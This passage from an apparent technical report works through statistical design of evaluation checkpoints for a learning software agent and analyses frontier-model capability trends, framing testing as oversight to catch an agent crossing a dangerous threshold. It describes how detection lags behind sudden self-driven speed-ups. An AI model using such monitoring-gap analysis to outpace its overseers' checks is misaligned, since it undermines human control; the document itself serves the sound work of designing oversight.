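The first inequality is an equality only if every trial is at 0 or 1, and the second only if x̄ is 1/2. The single best design therefore puts half the trials at each end, which gives a variance of 4v/T.

The same arithmetic applies to any experiment in which researchers choose the level of a treatment, such as a price or a dose. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, report that their students usually want to spread the sample evenly across the levels. Their example is a fundraising experiment that asked more than 50,000 supporters of a liberal organisation for donations and compared matching funds at ratios of 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, among other things. They calculate that if the effect of the ratio were linear, three equal groups would need 50% more people than two groups at 1:1 and 3:1.

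List and colleagues also recommend more observations where outcomes vary more, in proportion to the standard deviation. The standard deviation of one trial is 0.4 at a success rate of 20% and 0.5 at 50%, so the example agent should get four trials at the start for every five at the end. This reduces the variance by only about 1% compared with an equal split, so equal numbers are fine.

The two-end design can't detect acceleration, however many trials the developer runs. Suppose growth follows the curve β₀ + β₁x + β₂x². At x = 0 and x = 1, x² equals x, so both scores fit β₀ + (β₁ + β₂)x. The developer can therefore estimate the sum of β₁ and β₂, but not each one separately.

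Psychologists also criticize studies that measure people only twice. According to Brandmaier (2024), Parsons and McCormick found that individuals' growth rates estimated from two time points correlated poorly with the true rates. In a study of people, a third visit usually adds data. But a developer with a fixed number of trials would have to take some from the first and last checkpoints to run a third, which would make the estimated rate worse.

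### Why acceleration needs the middle

The simplest measure of acceleration is the second difference, which is the gain in the second half minus the gain in the first:

D = p(1) − 2p(½) + p(0)

For the quadratic curve, D equals β₂/2. If the developer runs n₀ trials at the start, nₘ in the middle and n₁ at the end, then

Var(D) = v(1/n₀ + 4/nₘ + 1/n₁)

The middle score counts double in D, so its variance counts four times. The best division of trials makes an extra trial reduce the variance of D equally at any of the three checkpoints. That requires 1/n₀² = 4/nₘ² = 1/n₁², so the middle gets twice as many trials as each end. With this 1:2:1 design, the variance of D is 16v/T.

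McClelland (1997) warns in *Optimal Design in Psychological Research* that the designs psychologists commonly use, with many levels and equal numbers of observations at each, are often inefficient for the questions they want to answer. List and colleagues, citing him, explain the 1:2:1 ratio by noting that the test compares the average of the two ends with the middle, so each side of the comparison should get half the observations.

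The next table shows how much information several schedules provide per trial, as a percentage of what the best design for each purpose provides. A schedule at 50% needs twice as many trials as the best one.

| Schedule | Information on the rate | Information on the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends, equal | 100% | 0% |
| Start, middle and end, 1:2:1 | 50% | 100% |
| Start, middle and end, equal | 67% | 89% |
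| Start, middle and end, 3:2:3 | 75% | 75% |
| Five evenly spaced, equal | 50% | 70% |
| Five evenly spaced, 2:1:2:1:2 | 56% | 80% |
| Five geometric (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), equal | 53% | 60% |
| Five front-loaded (tasks 0, 50, 150, 400, 1,000), equal | 54% | 53% |

The rate column assumes growth is linear. The geometric row covers the span from that schedule's first checkpoint to its last.

List and colleagues present the 3:2:3 design as a compromise for researchers who care about both quantities. A developer who wants five checkpoints can improve both estimates by running fewer trials at tasks 250 and 750, where they contribute least to estimating the quadratic term, and more at the other three checkpoints. Front-loading estimates acceleration poorly because four of its five checkpoints fall in the first 400 tasks. The mirror-image design, with checkpoints crowded towards the end, has the same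 two percentages.

### What it costs to detect acceleration

With a trial variance of 0.21 and 80% power, detecting a 10-point change between the two ends takes

T = 4 × 0.21 × (2.8/0.10)² ≈ 660 trials

For a 10-point second difference, the 4 becomes 16 and the total rises to about 2,640. If the developer repeats the same test tasks and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, both totals fall by about half.

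Ten points is also a large second difference. To show one that large, an agent that gains 30 points in total would have to gain 10 in the first half and 20 in the second. The agent that goes from 20% to 50% with its log-odds rising in a straight line gains 13.3 points and then 16.7, a second difference of 3.3 points. Detecting that would take nearly 24,000 trials, and the acceleration would disappear if the developer measured growth in log-odds instead.

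Checkpoint noise makes both the trend and the acceleration harder to detect. At the planning value of 2 points, detecting a 10-point change between the first and last checkpoints takes about 1,770 trials if each is tested on one day. With one test day at each of three checkpoints, the noise in the second difference D is √6 × 2, or 4.9 points, before trial noise. The minimum detectable second difference then can't fall below about 14 points, however many trials are run. Testing the first checkpoint over two days, the middle one over four and the last over two makes a 10-point second difference detectable, but it takes about 7,070 trials.

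A solution that takes less testing is to save the three snapshots and test them side by side on the same days. The weights in D are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero, so a disturbance that shifts all three scores equally cancels out. If it cancels completely, the requirement returns to 2,640 trials. The developer can't get this answer until task 1,000, so they still need some earlier tests for safety.

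For a straight-line trend, halving the number of tasks covered quadruples the trials needed to estimate the rate of change per task with the same precision. Rast and Hofer (2014), in *Longitudinal Design Considerations to Optimize Power to Detect Variances and Covariances*, criticise earlier simulations for confounding the number of assessments with the length of the study. Anyone who adds assessments by running the study longer may mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other. They also find that power is generally low in the first years of a long study, and recommend extra assessments then, including short bursts of intensive measurement.

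Shortening the record makes acceleration harder to detect by more than it does a trend. On a quadratic curve, the second difference grows with the square of the time covered, so a second difference of 10 points over 1,000 tasks is only 2.5 points over the first 500. To detect it by task 500, the developer would need about 42,000 trials, 16 times as many as at task 1,000. An early report that growth is "not accelerating" therefore means very little unless it includes the smallest acceleration the design could have detected.

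### Which spacing suits which curve

Growth can follow curves other than a quadratic. Timmons and Preacher compared schedules on six curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, a power curve, exponential growth and the S-shaped Gompertz curve. They simulated 50 individuals measured on 6, 11, 16 or 21 occasions over 60 units of time. They spaced the occasions evenly or concentrated them early, late, in the middle or at both ends. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they fitted the type of curve that had produced the data. They then recorded the average error and precision of the estimates.

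Timmons and Preacher's *Simulation results to accompany* lists the standard errors for every combination. The table shows some of those for six occasions, each divided by the standard error under even spacing. A value above 1 means the schedule did worse than even spacing.

| Curve and quantity | Early | Late | Middle | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
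| Quadratic, acceleration | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| Power curve, exponent | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Exponential, starting level | 2.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Gompertz, steepness | 2.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 3.63 |

Early spacing worked best for the power curve, which rises fastest at first and then slows a little. Late spacing worked best for exponential growth, but was only 3% better than even spacing. Early spacing did much worse for exponential growth because the simulated curve makes less than a tenth of its total gain in the first half, so early measurements show a nearly flat line. With 21 occasions instead of six, the standard error for early spacing was only 2% larger than for even spacing.

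The Gompertz curve stays near zero at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. With six measurement occasions, concentrating them in the middle gave the most precise estimate of the curve's steepness, while late spacing was best for estimating its final level. Early spacing underestimated the steepness by 36% on average, compared with an error of about 1% for even spacing. With 11 occasions, the average error under early spacing fell below 0.5%.

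The software may have caused part of that failure. The early-spacing estimates clustered tightly around the wrong steepness, which is odd when the fitted curve has the right form. Timmons and Preacher's *Customizable R code to accompany* includes a script adapted from the study. When a fit fails, this script records the previous result again. If the original program did the same, repeated failures could have produced such a cluster. A schedule that makes fits fail is still poor, but the 36% may not measure its bias accurately.

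Timmons and Preacher conclude that researchers studying curves of the last three types should generally concentrate measurements where the curve bends most. They define bending as the size of the second derivative, which is greatest at the start of the power curve and at the end of the exponential. They place the Gompertz curve's sharpest bend at time 29.6, near the middle. But with the equation and parameter values they report, the second derivative is largest at about time 14, with a smaller peak near 26. The Gompertz result therefore supports their rule less than they suggest.

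A safer rule is to place checkpoints where the plausible curves differ most. Two exponential curves with slightly different growth rates are almost identical early on and far apart at the end, so late measurements distinguish them. Two agents that both finish at 50% but learn at different speeds differ most partway through.

The simulation differs from agent testing in three ways. It used fifty individuals, far more than the number of lineages most developers will run. Each extra occasion brought extra data, whereas a developer with a fixed budget must divide the same trials among more checkpoints. The comparisons between spacings with the same number of occasions therefore apply more directly than those between 6 and 21 occasions. Timmons and Preacher also always fitted the right type of curve, but a developer won't know which type that is.

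### When to space checkpoints geometrically

In a geometric schedule, the agent's experience at each checkpoint is a fixed multiple of its experience at the previous one. If experience doubles between checkpoints and the last of five is at task 1,000, they fall at about tasks 62, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. Every doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm of experience, so the checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

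Geometric spacing suits an agent that gains about as much from each doubling of its experience as from the last. *EdgeBench* plotted the log-odds of the score against the logarithm of time, and the average curves were straight lines. If the example agent gained 30 points over four doublings, it would gain 7.5 points between each pair of geometric checkpoints. With five evenly spaced checkpoints over the same span, about 17 of the 30 points would fall between the first and the second.

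If the agent instead gains a steady 3 points per 100 tasks, the gains between geometric checkpoints are about 1.9, 3.8, 7.5 and 15 points. The success rate is nearly the same at the first three checkpoints, and half of the growth happens in the final gap of 500 tasks.

For a gentle curve, choosing the wrong axis loses little information. On a logarithmic axis, the five geometric checkpoints provide 50% of the possible information on the rate and 70% on the quadratic term, while five checkpoints evenly spaced by task over the same span provide 51% and 59%. The larger risk is missing a change during a long gap between checkpoints, especially a sudden change in the rate of growth.

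Geometric spacing is most useful when the developer doesn't know the time scale. An agent might stop improving after 30 tasks or after 3,000, and a doubling schedule puts a similar number of checkpoints around either point. It also works for an agent with no planned retirement date, because eleven checkpoints cover tasks 1 to 1,024 and ten more extend the record past a million. The main weakness for a developer concerned about safety is that the agent goes longer and longer without a test. The developer could solve this by setting a maximum gap, for example by doubling the interval until it reaches 250 tasks and then keeping it there.

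A geometric schedule can't include task 0, because every multiple of zero is zero. Leaving out the first 62 tasks lowers both figures in the information table to about 46%, measured over the full 1,000 tasks. To include task 0, the developer can add a fixed number to the task count before taking logarithms. Adding 50 to the front-loaded schedule of tasks 0, 50, 150, 400 and 1,000 gives 50, 100, 200, 450 and 1,050, which is roughly geometric because each number is twice the one before or slightly more.

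### Schedules for an unknown shape

A developer who doesn't know the curve's shape can compare schedules on several possible shapes. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, either at a slowing pace, as 20 + 30√x percent, or at an increasing pace, as 20 + 30x³ percent. The table gives the number of trials needed to detect each bend with the quadratic term at 80% power, again with a trial variance of 0.21 and no checkpoint noise.

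| Schedule | Slowing growth | Speeding growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 0, 500, 1,000, in the ratio 1:2:1 | 1,700 | 520 |
| Five evenly spaced, 2:1:2:1:2 | 1,900 | 650 |
| Five evenly spaced, equal | 2,100 | 740 |
| Front-loaded (0, 50, 150, 400, 1,000) | 2,400 | 1,150 |
| Late-dense (0, 600, 850, 950, 1,000) | 4,300 | 850 |

Front-loading needs more trials than even spacing in both cases, even though the slowing agent makes its fastest progress at the start. A bend shows up as a gap between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. That gap is widest at task 250 for the slowing agent and near task 580 for the other, and both crowded schedules have few checkpoints in that region. Front-loading therefore isn't the best way to detect that growth has slowed, though it is useful for measuring how quickly an early rise happens.

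The 1:2:1 design does best on both curves, but it cannot reveal some shapes. If the agent stays at 20% until task 350 and then climbs steadily to 50% by task 650, the three scores will be about 20%, 35% and 50%, which look like steady growth. Five evenly spaced checkpoints would show 20%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 50%. The quadratic term would still be zero because the curve is symmetrical, so the developer has to look at the scores or test for any departure from a straight line. The 2:1:2:1:2 design can reveal this pattern and is only slightly less precise in the other two cases.

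Some developers will report a straight line whatever the shape of the growth, because a line is easy to explain. The two-end design gives them a precise line that can be systematically wrong. If growth is quadratic with a second difference of 10 points, a line through the true values at the ends is 5 points too high in the middle, and its typical error over the agent's life is 3.7 points. Testing at about tasks 211 and 789 instead would reduce that error to 1.5 points but raise the standard error of the slope by 73%. This change only makes sense if the developer has enough trials and cares more about describing the whole curve than about the total gain.

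### Letting pilot data choose the times

Ji and Müller (2016), in *Optimal Designs for Longitudinal and Functional Data*, choose measurement times without assuming a formula for growth. They treat each individual's history as a smooth random curve, an approach called functional data analysis, and aim to reconstruct each curve as accurately as possible from a few measurements.

The method starts with a pilot study, from which it estimates the average curve, the noise variance σ² and the covariance between the true values at any two times. The pilot can consist of a few noisy measurements per individual at irregular times, because the method pools everyone's data. For any set of planned times, the scores at those times then give a best linear prediction of the rest of the curve. A score receives more weight if it covaries strongly with the value to be predicted. Ji and Müller choose the times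 that maximise

∫ γ(t)ᵀ (Γ + σ²I)⁻¹ γ(t) dt

Here γ(t) lists the covariances between the value at time t and the values at the planned times, Γ contains the covariances among the values at those times, and I is the identity matrix. The integral is the amount of variation between individuals that the planned measurements can predict. One example uses irregular body mass index records from the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging to choose three ages for future measurements.

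The best times depend on how lineages come to differ. Suppose they begin as identical copies and the developer can test each one only once. If every lineage has its own constant rate of learning, they differ most at the end, so the best time is task 1,000. If they drift apart as a random walk and the test has no noise, the integral is proportional to t − 2t²/3, where t runs from 0 to 1, and is largest at t = 3/4, or task 750. A test there would predict 75% of the variation between the lineages' curves, compared with 67% for a test at task 500 or 1,000. Test noise makes the best time later.

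Ji and Müller also describe a version for choosing the times that best predict a separate outcome. A developer could use it to find which early checkpoints best forecast a lineage's success rate at task 1,000.

Both versions need a pilot with many lineages, because a single lineage can't show how histories differ. In simulations, the chosen times did considerably better than random ones, but this is a weak comparison because few planners would pick times at random. The method targets each lineage's departure from the average, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants only the average rate or who is following one agent.

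### Why engineers sometimes avoid equal intervals

One result from engineering appears to be evidence against even spacing. In a degradation test, engineers estimate how long products will last by inspecting a sample as it wears. Tung and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Designs for Gamma Degradation Tests* that equal intervals are the least efficient choice when the number of products, the number of inspections and the total time are fixed. The best schedule has one long interval and makes all the others as short as practical constraints allow. The order of the intervals makes no difference.

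The proof concerns a gamma process, in which wear builds up in random, independent steps that are never negative. One parameter sets the average rate of wear, and another, α, sets how irregular it is. The precision of the average rate depends only on the length of the test, so intermediate inspections add nothing to it. They help only with α. Each interval of length Δt adds an amount of information about α proportional to

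x²ψ₁(x) − x, where x = αΔt

and ψ₁ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This quantity falls from 1 for a very short interval to 1/2 for a very long one. Replacing long equal intervals with short ones can therefore at most double what each interval contributes. With five intervals, one of which has to stay long, the total gain can't exceed 80%.

Engineers care about α because irregular wear affects when a product will fail. α would matter for an agent if its true capability rose in uneven steps and the developer wanted to know how uneven they were. But the gamma model assumes that every inspection measures the product's exact state. Two snapshots of an agent taken ten tasks apart would differ mainly by test noise, so the developer would learn little about its growth from very short intervals. An agent's success rate can also fall, which a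 gamma process doesn't allow.

The result is limited even within engineering. Tung and Chen note that under two other common models of wear, the Wiener process and the inverse Gaussian process, the timing of inspections before the end makes no difference. Under the gamma process, when inspections are free, the best schedule is to inspect as often as possible, which again gives equal intervals. The theorem therefore gives a developer estimating a trend no reason to abandon even spacing.

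### Choosing a schedule and checking it

To estimate a trend or a gradual acceleration, a sensible default is five evenly spaced checkpoints, with twice as many trials at the first, third and fifth as at the second and fourth. The developer should have a specific reason for choosing a different design.

| Schedule | Reason to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends | Only the total gain matters, or earlier evidence supports a straight line | Says nothing about shape |
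| Even | The shape is unknown | Can blur a very fast early rise |
| Front-loaded | A pilot shows a fast early rise, and its speed matters | Measures late growth badly |
| Geometric | The time scale is unknown, or the agent has no planned end date | Ever longer gaps, unless the developer sets a maximum |
| Late-dense | Earlier lineages speeded up towards the end | Measures slowing growth badly |

A developer whose checkpoint schedule is good for describing growth may still detect a threshold crossing too late.

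The formulas above assume simple curves and equal trial variances. A simulation can drop those assumptions, and on one snapshot's worth of planning it costs almost nothing compared with running an agent. The script from Timmons and Preacher asks the user for a schedule, a curve, its parameter values, the amount of noise and the number of individuals. For an agent, the procedure looks like this:

1. Write down several curves that the agent might follow, including a flat one, a straight line, one that slows, one that speeds up and an S-shape.
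2. For each lineage, draw a random departure from the curve. Add a random shift for each test day to represent checkpoint noise, then draw the number of successes at each checkpoint from a binomial distribution.
3. Fit the model that the developer plans to use on the real results, and apply the same test for growth or acceleration.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. Record how often the test detects the effect, the average error, the spread of the estimates and the number of failed fits.
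5. Do the same for every candidate schedule with the same total compute, including set-up, and with checkpoint noise of both 2 and 4 points.

Anyone who adapts the published script should make three changes. The script draws the differences between individuals once and reuses them in all 1,000 repetitions, so a developer who wants to generalise to new lineages should draw new differences for each repetition. When a fit fails, the script records the previous result, but it should count the failure instead. It also generates scores by adding normally distributed errors, and should generate counts of successes and failures instead.

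Before relying on the program, the developer can check it against a case with a known answer. Five evenly spaced checkpoints with 102 trials each and 2 points of checkpoint noise should give a standard error of about 6.3 points for total growth in one lineage. On the straight-line curve, a test for acceleration at the 5% level should falsely detect acceleration in about 5% of repetitions, if the test measures growth on the same scale as the simulated line.

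The developer can then reject any schedule that fails badly on a plausible curve, even if it performs best on the curve that seems most likely. Small differences between the remaining schedules don't matter. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a schedule estimated at 81% may be no better than one estimated at 79%.

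## Detecting a sudden change in the rate of growth

An agent's learning can speed up suddenly. Suppose the software-maintenance agent gains 3 points per 100 tasks until task 500, when it writes itself a debugging tool that helps it learn more from every later task. From then on it gains 8 points per 100 tasks, and it reaches the 50% threshold at about task 690 instead of task 1,000. A quadratic curve would represent this sudden change as gradual acceleration across all the agent's tasks, so the developer needs a model whose slope can change abruptly.

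### The two-line model

The simplest such model joins two straight lines:

p(x) = β₀ + β₁x + δ · max(0, x − τ)

Here τ is the task at which the rate changes, called the break, and δ is the amount added to the rate after the break. The last term is zero before the break. In the example, β₀ is 20%, β₁ is 3 points per 100 tasks, δ is 5 points per 100 tasks, and τ is 500.

If the developer knows the break date τ, this is an ordinary regression with one extra column, and the usual test of whether δ is zero works. Otherwise, the developer has to try many values of τ and keep the one that fits best. Noise will make a few dates fit well even for an agent that never sped up, so an ordinary 5% test on the best-fitting date will give a false positive more than 5% of the time. The standard theory doesn't apply, because it assumes that every parameter has a true value, and τ has none when there is no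 break. The developer can instead simulate agents that grow in a straight line, run the same search on each, and set the cut-off so that only 5% of them exceed it.

Suppose the developer tests at every 100th task from 0 to 1,000, and each score has an error of 5 points. If the developer knows that the break came at task 500, the power to detect it is 76%. If the developer instead tries nine possible break points and divides the 5% false-positive risk among them, the estimate must exceed 2.77 standard errors rather than 1.96, and the power drops to about 45%. Dividing the risk this way is too cautious because tests at neighbouring break points give similar results. A cut-off found by simulation would put the power between the two figures.

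A developer knows the date a new tool was installed, and the logs record the date of each skill the agent writes for itself. But the agent may write dozens of skills, and picking the one that came just before a rise in the scores is another way of searching the scores for a change. The developer should list in advance the few events that could plausibly speed up learning.

A new tool can also raise the score immediately without affecting how fast the agent learns afterwards. Suppose the score jumps by 10 points and the old rate continues. If a developer knows the earlier line and fits the two-line model to checkpoints 100, 200 and 300 tasks after the jump, they will estimate an extra rate of 4.3 points per 100 tasks, nearly as large as the real change in the first example. Adding a term for a jump at τ prevents this mistake, but the developer needs a longer record.

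### Where to put the checkpoints

Researchers have done little work on how to design studies that detect a sudden change in the rate of growth. White, Muniz-Terrera and Matthews say the same of medical and ecological studies in *Sample size and classification error for Bayesian change-point models*. *Optimal Study Design for Reducing Variances of Coefficient Estimators in Change-Point Models* (2020) looks for the dates of a fixed number of patient visits that give the most power to identify accelerated decline. The closest match to the developer's problem is *Optimal number and allocation of data collection points*, which looks for efficient designs for growth curves made of two straight lines, holding either the total number of data points or the sample size constant. It covers cases where researchers know the date of the break, know only an interval that contains it, or know nothing about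 it.

For a single agent, a short calculation gives workable designs for all three, again with x running from 0 to 1, trial variance v and no checkpoint noise. With a known break, the extra rate is the second slope minus the first:

δ = [p(1) − p(τ)]/(1 − τ) − [p(τ) − p(0)]/τ

The best design allocates trials in proportion to the size of each score's weight in this formula. The weight on p(τ) always equals the other two combined, so half the trials belong at the break itself. The start gets a share of (1 − τ)/2 and the end gets τ/2. For a break at task 500, that is the 1:2:1 design that is also best for a quadratic curve. For a break at task 250 it is 3:4:1, because a small error at task 0 has a large effect on a slope measured over only 250 tasks. With T trials in total, the variance is

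Var(δ) = 4v / (T τ²(1 − τ)²)

A break at task 250 therefore takes about 1.8 times as many trials to detect as an equally large one at task 500.

If the developer installs a tool at task 400 and the agent may need up to 200 tasks to start using it well, the growth rate changes between tasks 400 and 600. With equal numbers of trials at tasks 0, 400, 600 and 1,000, the first two checkpoints give the slope before the change and the last two give the slope after it. Both slopes are correct wherever the change falls in that interval, and the point where the two lines cross estimates when it happened.

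When the timing of the break is unknown, even spacing is the natural choice. Three checkpoints are too few, because growth that speeds up by 5 points per 100 tasks at task 500 produces the same scores at tasks 0, 500 and 1,000 as growth that speeds up by 10 points per 100 tasks at task 750. Five evenly spaced checkpoints with equal trials provide about 56% of the information that the best design would, whether the break comes at task 250, 500 or 750. The next table gives the number of trials needed to detect a speed-up of 5 points per 100 tasks at task 500, with 80% power and a trial variance of 0.21.

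| What the developer knows | Checkpoints | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| The break is at task 500 | 0, 500, 1,000 in the ratio 1:2:1 | 420 |
| The break is between tasks 400 and 600 | 0, 400, 600, 1,000, equal | 660 |
| Nothing beforehand, but the logs later give the date | Five evenly spaced, equal | 750 |
| Nothing, so the developer tries tasks 250, 500 and 750 | Five evenly spaced, equal | 1,000 |

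### How long a break takes to show

These designs use the agent's whole life. A developer watching a live agent also wants to know how soon after a break the evidence will be strong enough. In the simplest case, the developer already knows the earlier line and the date of the break. Subtracting the earlier line from each later score leaves

rⱼ = δsⱼ + eⱼ

where sⱼ is the time from the break to checkpoint j and eⱼ is an error with variance σ². The least-squares estimate of δ is Σsr/Σs², and its variance is σ²/Σs². Power therefore depends on the squared ratio of δ to its standard error:

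δ²Σs²/σ²

For 80% power this has to reach 2.8², or about 7.8.

An error of 5 points corresponds to 100 trials when the planning value for checkpoint noise is 2 points. If the agent gains 5 extra points per 100 tasks and the developer runs a checkpoint every 100 tasks, the quantity is 1 after the first checkpoint, 1 + 4 = 5 after the second and 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 after the third. The power rises from 17% to 61% and then 96%, so the developer needs three checkpoints, or 300 tasks.

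Testing twice as often, with half the trials at each checkpoint, does not shorten the delay in this example. If the developer tests every 50 tasks, the error variance of each score doubles (leaving out checkpoint noise). The quantity is then 6.9 after five checkpoints and 11.4 after six, so the delay is again 300 tasks. By then the example agent's success rate is 59%. The agent crossed the threshold about 190 tasks after the break, before the developer could establish that its growth had changed.

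An approximation shows why frequency matters so little. With checkpoints at a spacing of h, Σs² is roughly D³/3h after a time D, so the delay is

D ≈ (3 × 7.8 × σ²h/δ²)^(1/3)

The detection delay stays the same if the spacing between checkpoints, h, is halved and the variance of each checkpoint's score, σ², is doubled. Running more trials shortens the delay, but only in proportion to the cube root of the number of trials, so halving the delay takes eight times as many. If the increase in an agent's growth rate is twice as large, detecting it takes 63% as long.

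Each checkpoint uses a fixed amount of compute for set-up, so testing more often leaves less compute for trials. In the next table, every schedule uses the same compute per 100 tasks, setting up a checkpoint uses the same compute as 20 trials, and checkpoint noise is 2 points. The delay is measured from the break to the first checkpoint with at least 80% power to detect it. The average delay assumes that the break is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints.

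| Spacing | Trials per checkpoint | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 200 tasks | 220 | 310 tasks | 410 tasks |
| Every 100 tasks | 100 | 290 tasks | 340 tasks |
| Every 50 tasks | 40 | 300 tasks | 320 tasks |
| Every 25 tasks | 10 | 370 tasks | 380 tasks |

Checkpoints spaced anywhere from 50 to 200 tasks apart give about the same average wait, and a spacing of 50 or 100 avoids the longest waits. At a spacing of 25 tasks, set-up uses two-thirds of the compute.

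Uncertainty about the agent's past lengthens the delay much more. If the earlier line is estimated from six checkpoints at tasks 0 to 500, with the same 5-point errors, the developer needs six more checkpoints after the break instead of three. The sixth would fall at task 1,100, when the agent has already finished its work. If the developer knows the earlier line but has to allow for a jump, the delay is 500 tasks. Having to search for an unknown break date makes either delay longer. All these figures assume a single test at a checkpoint chosen in advance, so they don't account for the extra false alarms that come from testing after every checkpoint.

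Developers who save snapshots can shorten this delay. A developer who suspects a break can run several hundred more trials, spread over several days, on the snapshots from before it until the earlier growth line is nearly certain. This brings the delay back down towards 300 tasks. The developer should also retest the snapshot that raised the suspicion and leave its original score out of the test for a break.

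### Choosing a window on the record of frontier models

The best-known growth series in AI raises the same difficulties. METR estimates the task length that each new model completes in half its attempts, and fits a straight line to its logarithm against the release date. The slope gives a doubling time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original set of tasks with a larger one, and the doubling time depended heavily on where the fit began:

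| Models included | Original 170 tasks | New 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

On the new tasks, the three windows correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. A switch from slower to faster growth would produce this pattern, since a later start leaves out more of the slow period. But anyone who picks the start after looking at the chart is searching for a break without correcting for the search, and a short window contains few points. The first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related objection that the trend is visible over several years, but over shorter periods noise hides differences between models that are obviously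 unequal.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, fits the two-line model with an unknown date to Epoch AI's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. The researchers tried 5,000 dates and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best, with growth rising from 8.3 index points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

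The evidence for a speed-up is therefore better than the evidence for its date. One reason is that no model beat GPT-4's March 2023 record until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which leaves an eleven-month gap in the series where the break may lie. The two-line model also beat a single line on AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Both scores counted the date as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty for a search over 5,000 dates. On METR's series, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, half a year later.

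It is less clear whether this was a sudden break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four series and checked how well each predicted the rest. Three series sped up. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models showed a jump in level and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The fourth series showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out.

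A series like this can show that the best available systems improved faster after some date, but not how a learning agent speeds up, because each point is a different model with its own training. The faster improvement may come from a new training method or from companies releasing models sooner. A developer should not take the value of δ for a learning agent from these figures.

Much of an apparent break in the growth rate can come from the test. When METR later changed its tasks, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time over the full series hardly changed, but the earliest points in that series still come from the old tasks.

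The time-horizon scale probably also accounts for some of the faster growth in METR's two shorter windows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both windows begin in this easier range, since GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and GPT-4o had one of about 5 minutes in May 2024.

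The newest points influence the second slope most, and they are also the least certain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 hours to 7.2 when the analysis leaves out the publicly available tasks. At one doubling every 88.6 days, that difference equals about two months of progress. According to the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so a further speed-up would be hard to see in that range until the suite grows.

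Growth rates have been more robust than individual estimates. Poleg, using a later METR file with 26 models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic scale, but an error that grows with task difficulty would bend the line. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible cause of such an error, that the people timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled.

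METR's review of Anthropic's internal data suggests a second break. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

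This case also required telling a single jump from a faster rate of growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with growth continuing at the old rate afterwards. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in thezvi's view, ruled out a single jump. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three internal models stronger than any released to the public, so thezvi's conclusion depends on very few data points at the end of the trend.

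## Scheduling checkpoints to catch a threshold crossing

An agent can reach a dangerous level before its developer can show that its growth has sped up. When the software-maintenance agent wrote itself a debugging tool at task 500, the developer needed 300 more tasks to detect the faster growth, but the agent crossed the 50% threshold after about 190 more. The developer can act in time without knowing the shape of the growth curve, but it has to know how high the success rate could be now, how far it could rise before the next test, and how long people would need to add safeguards.

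A schedule that works well for estimating a growth rate can therefore be slow to catch a threshold crossing. Extra trials at tasks 0 and 1,000 make the rate estimate more precise, but they don't reveal a crossing between those tasks any sooner.

### Weighing the cost of tests against the cost of delay

One approach puts a price on both testing and lateness. Suppose a checkpoint costs k, and each task that the agent does beyond the threshold before the developer finds out costs d. Let λ be the crossing rate, the probability per task that an agent still below the threshold crosses it. If the developer tests every h tasks, testing costs k/h per task. A crossing falls on average halfway between two tests and goes unnoticed for h/2 tasks, so delay costs λdh/2 per task. The total is

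k/h + λdh/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

h = √(2k/(λd))

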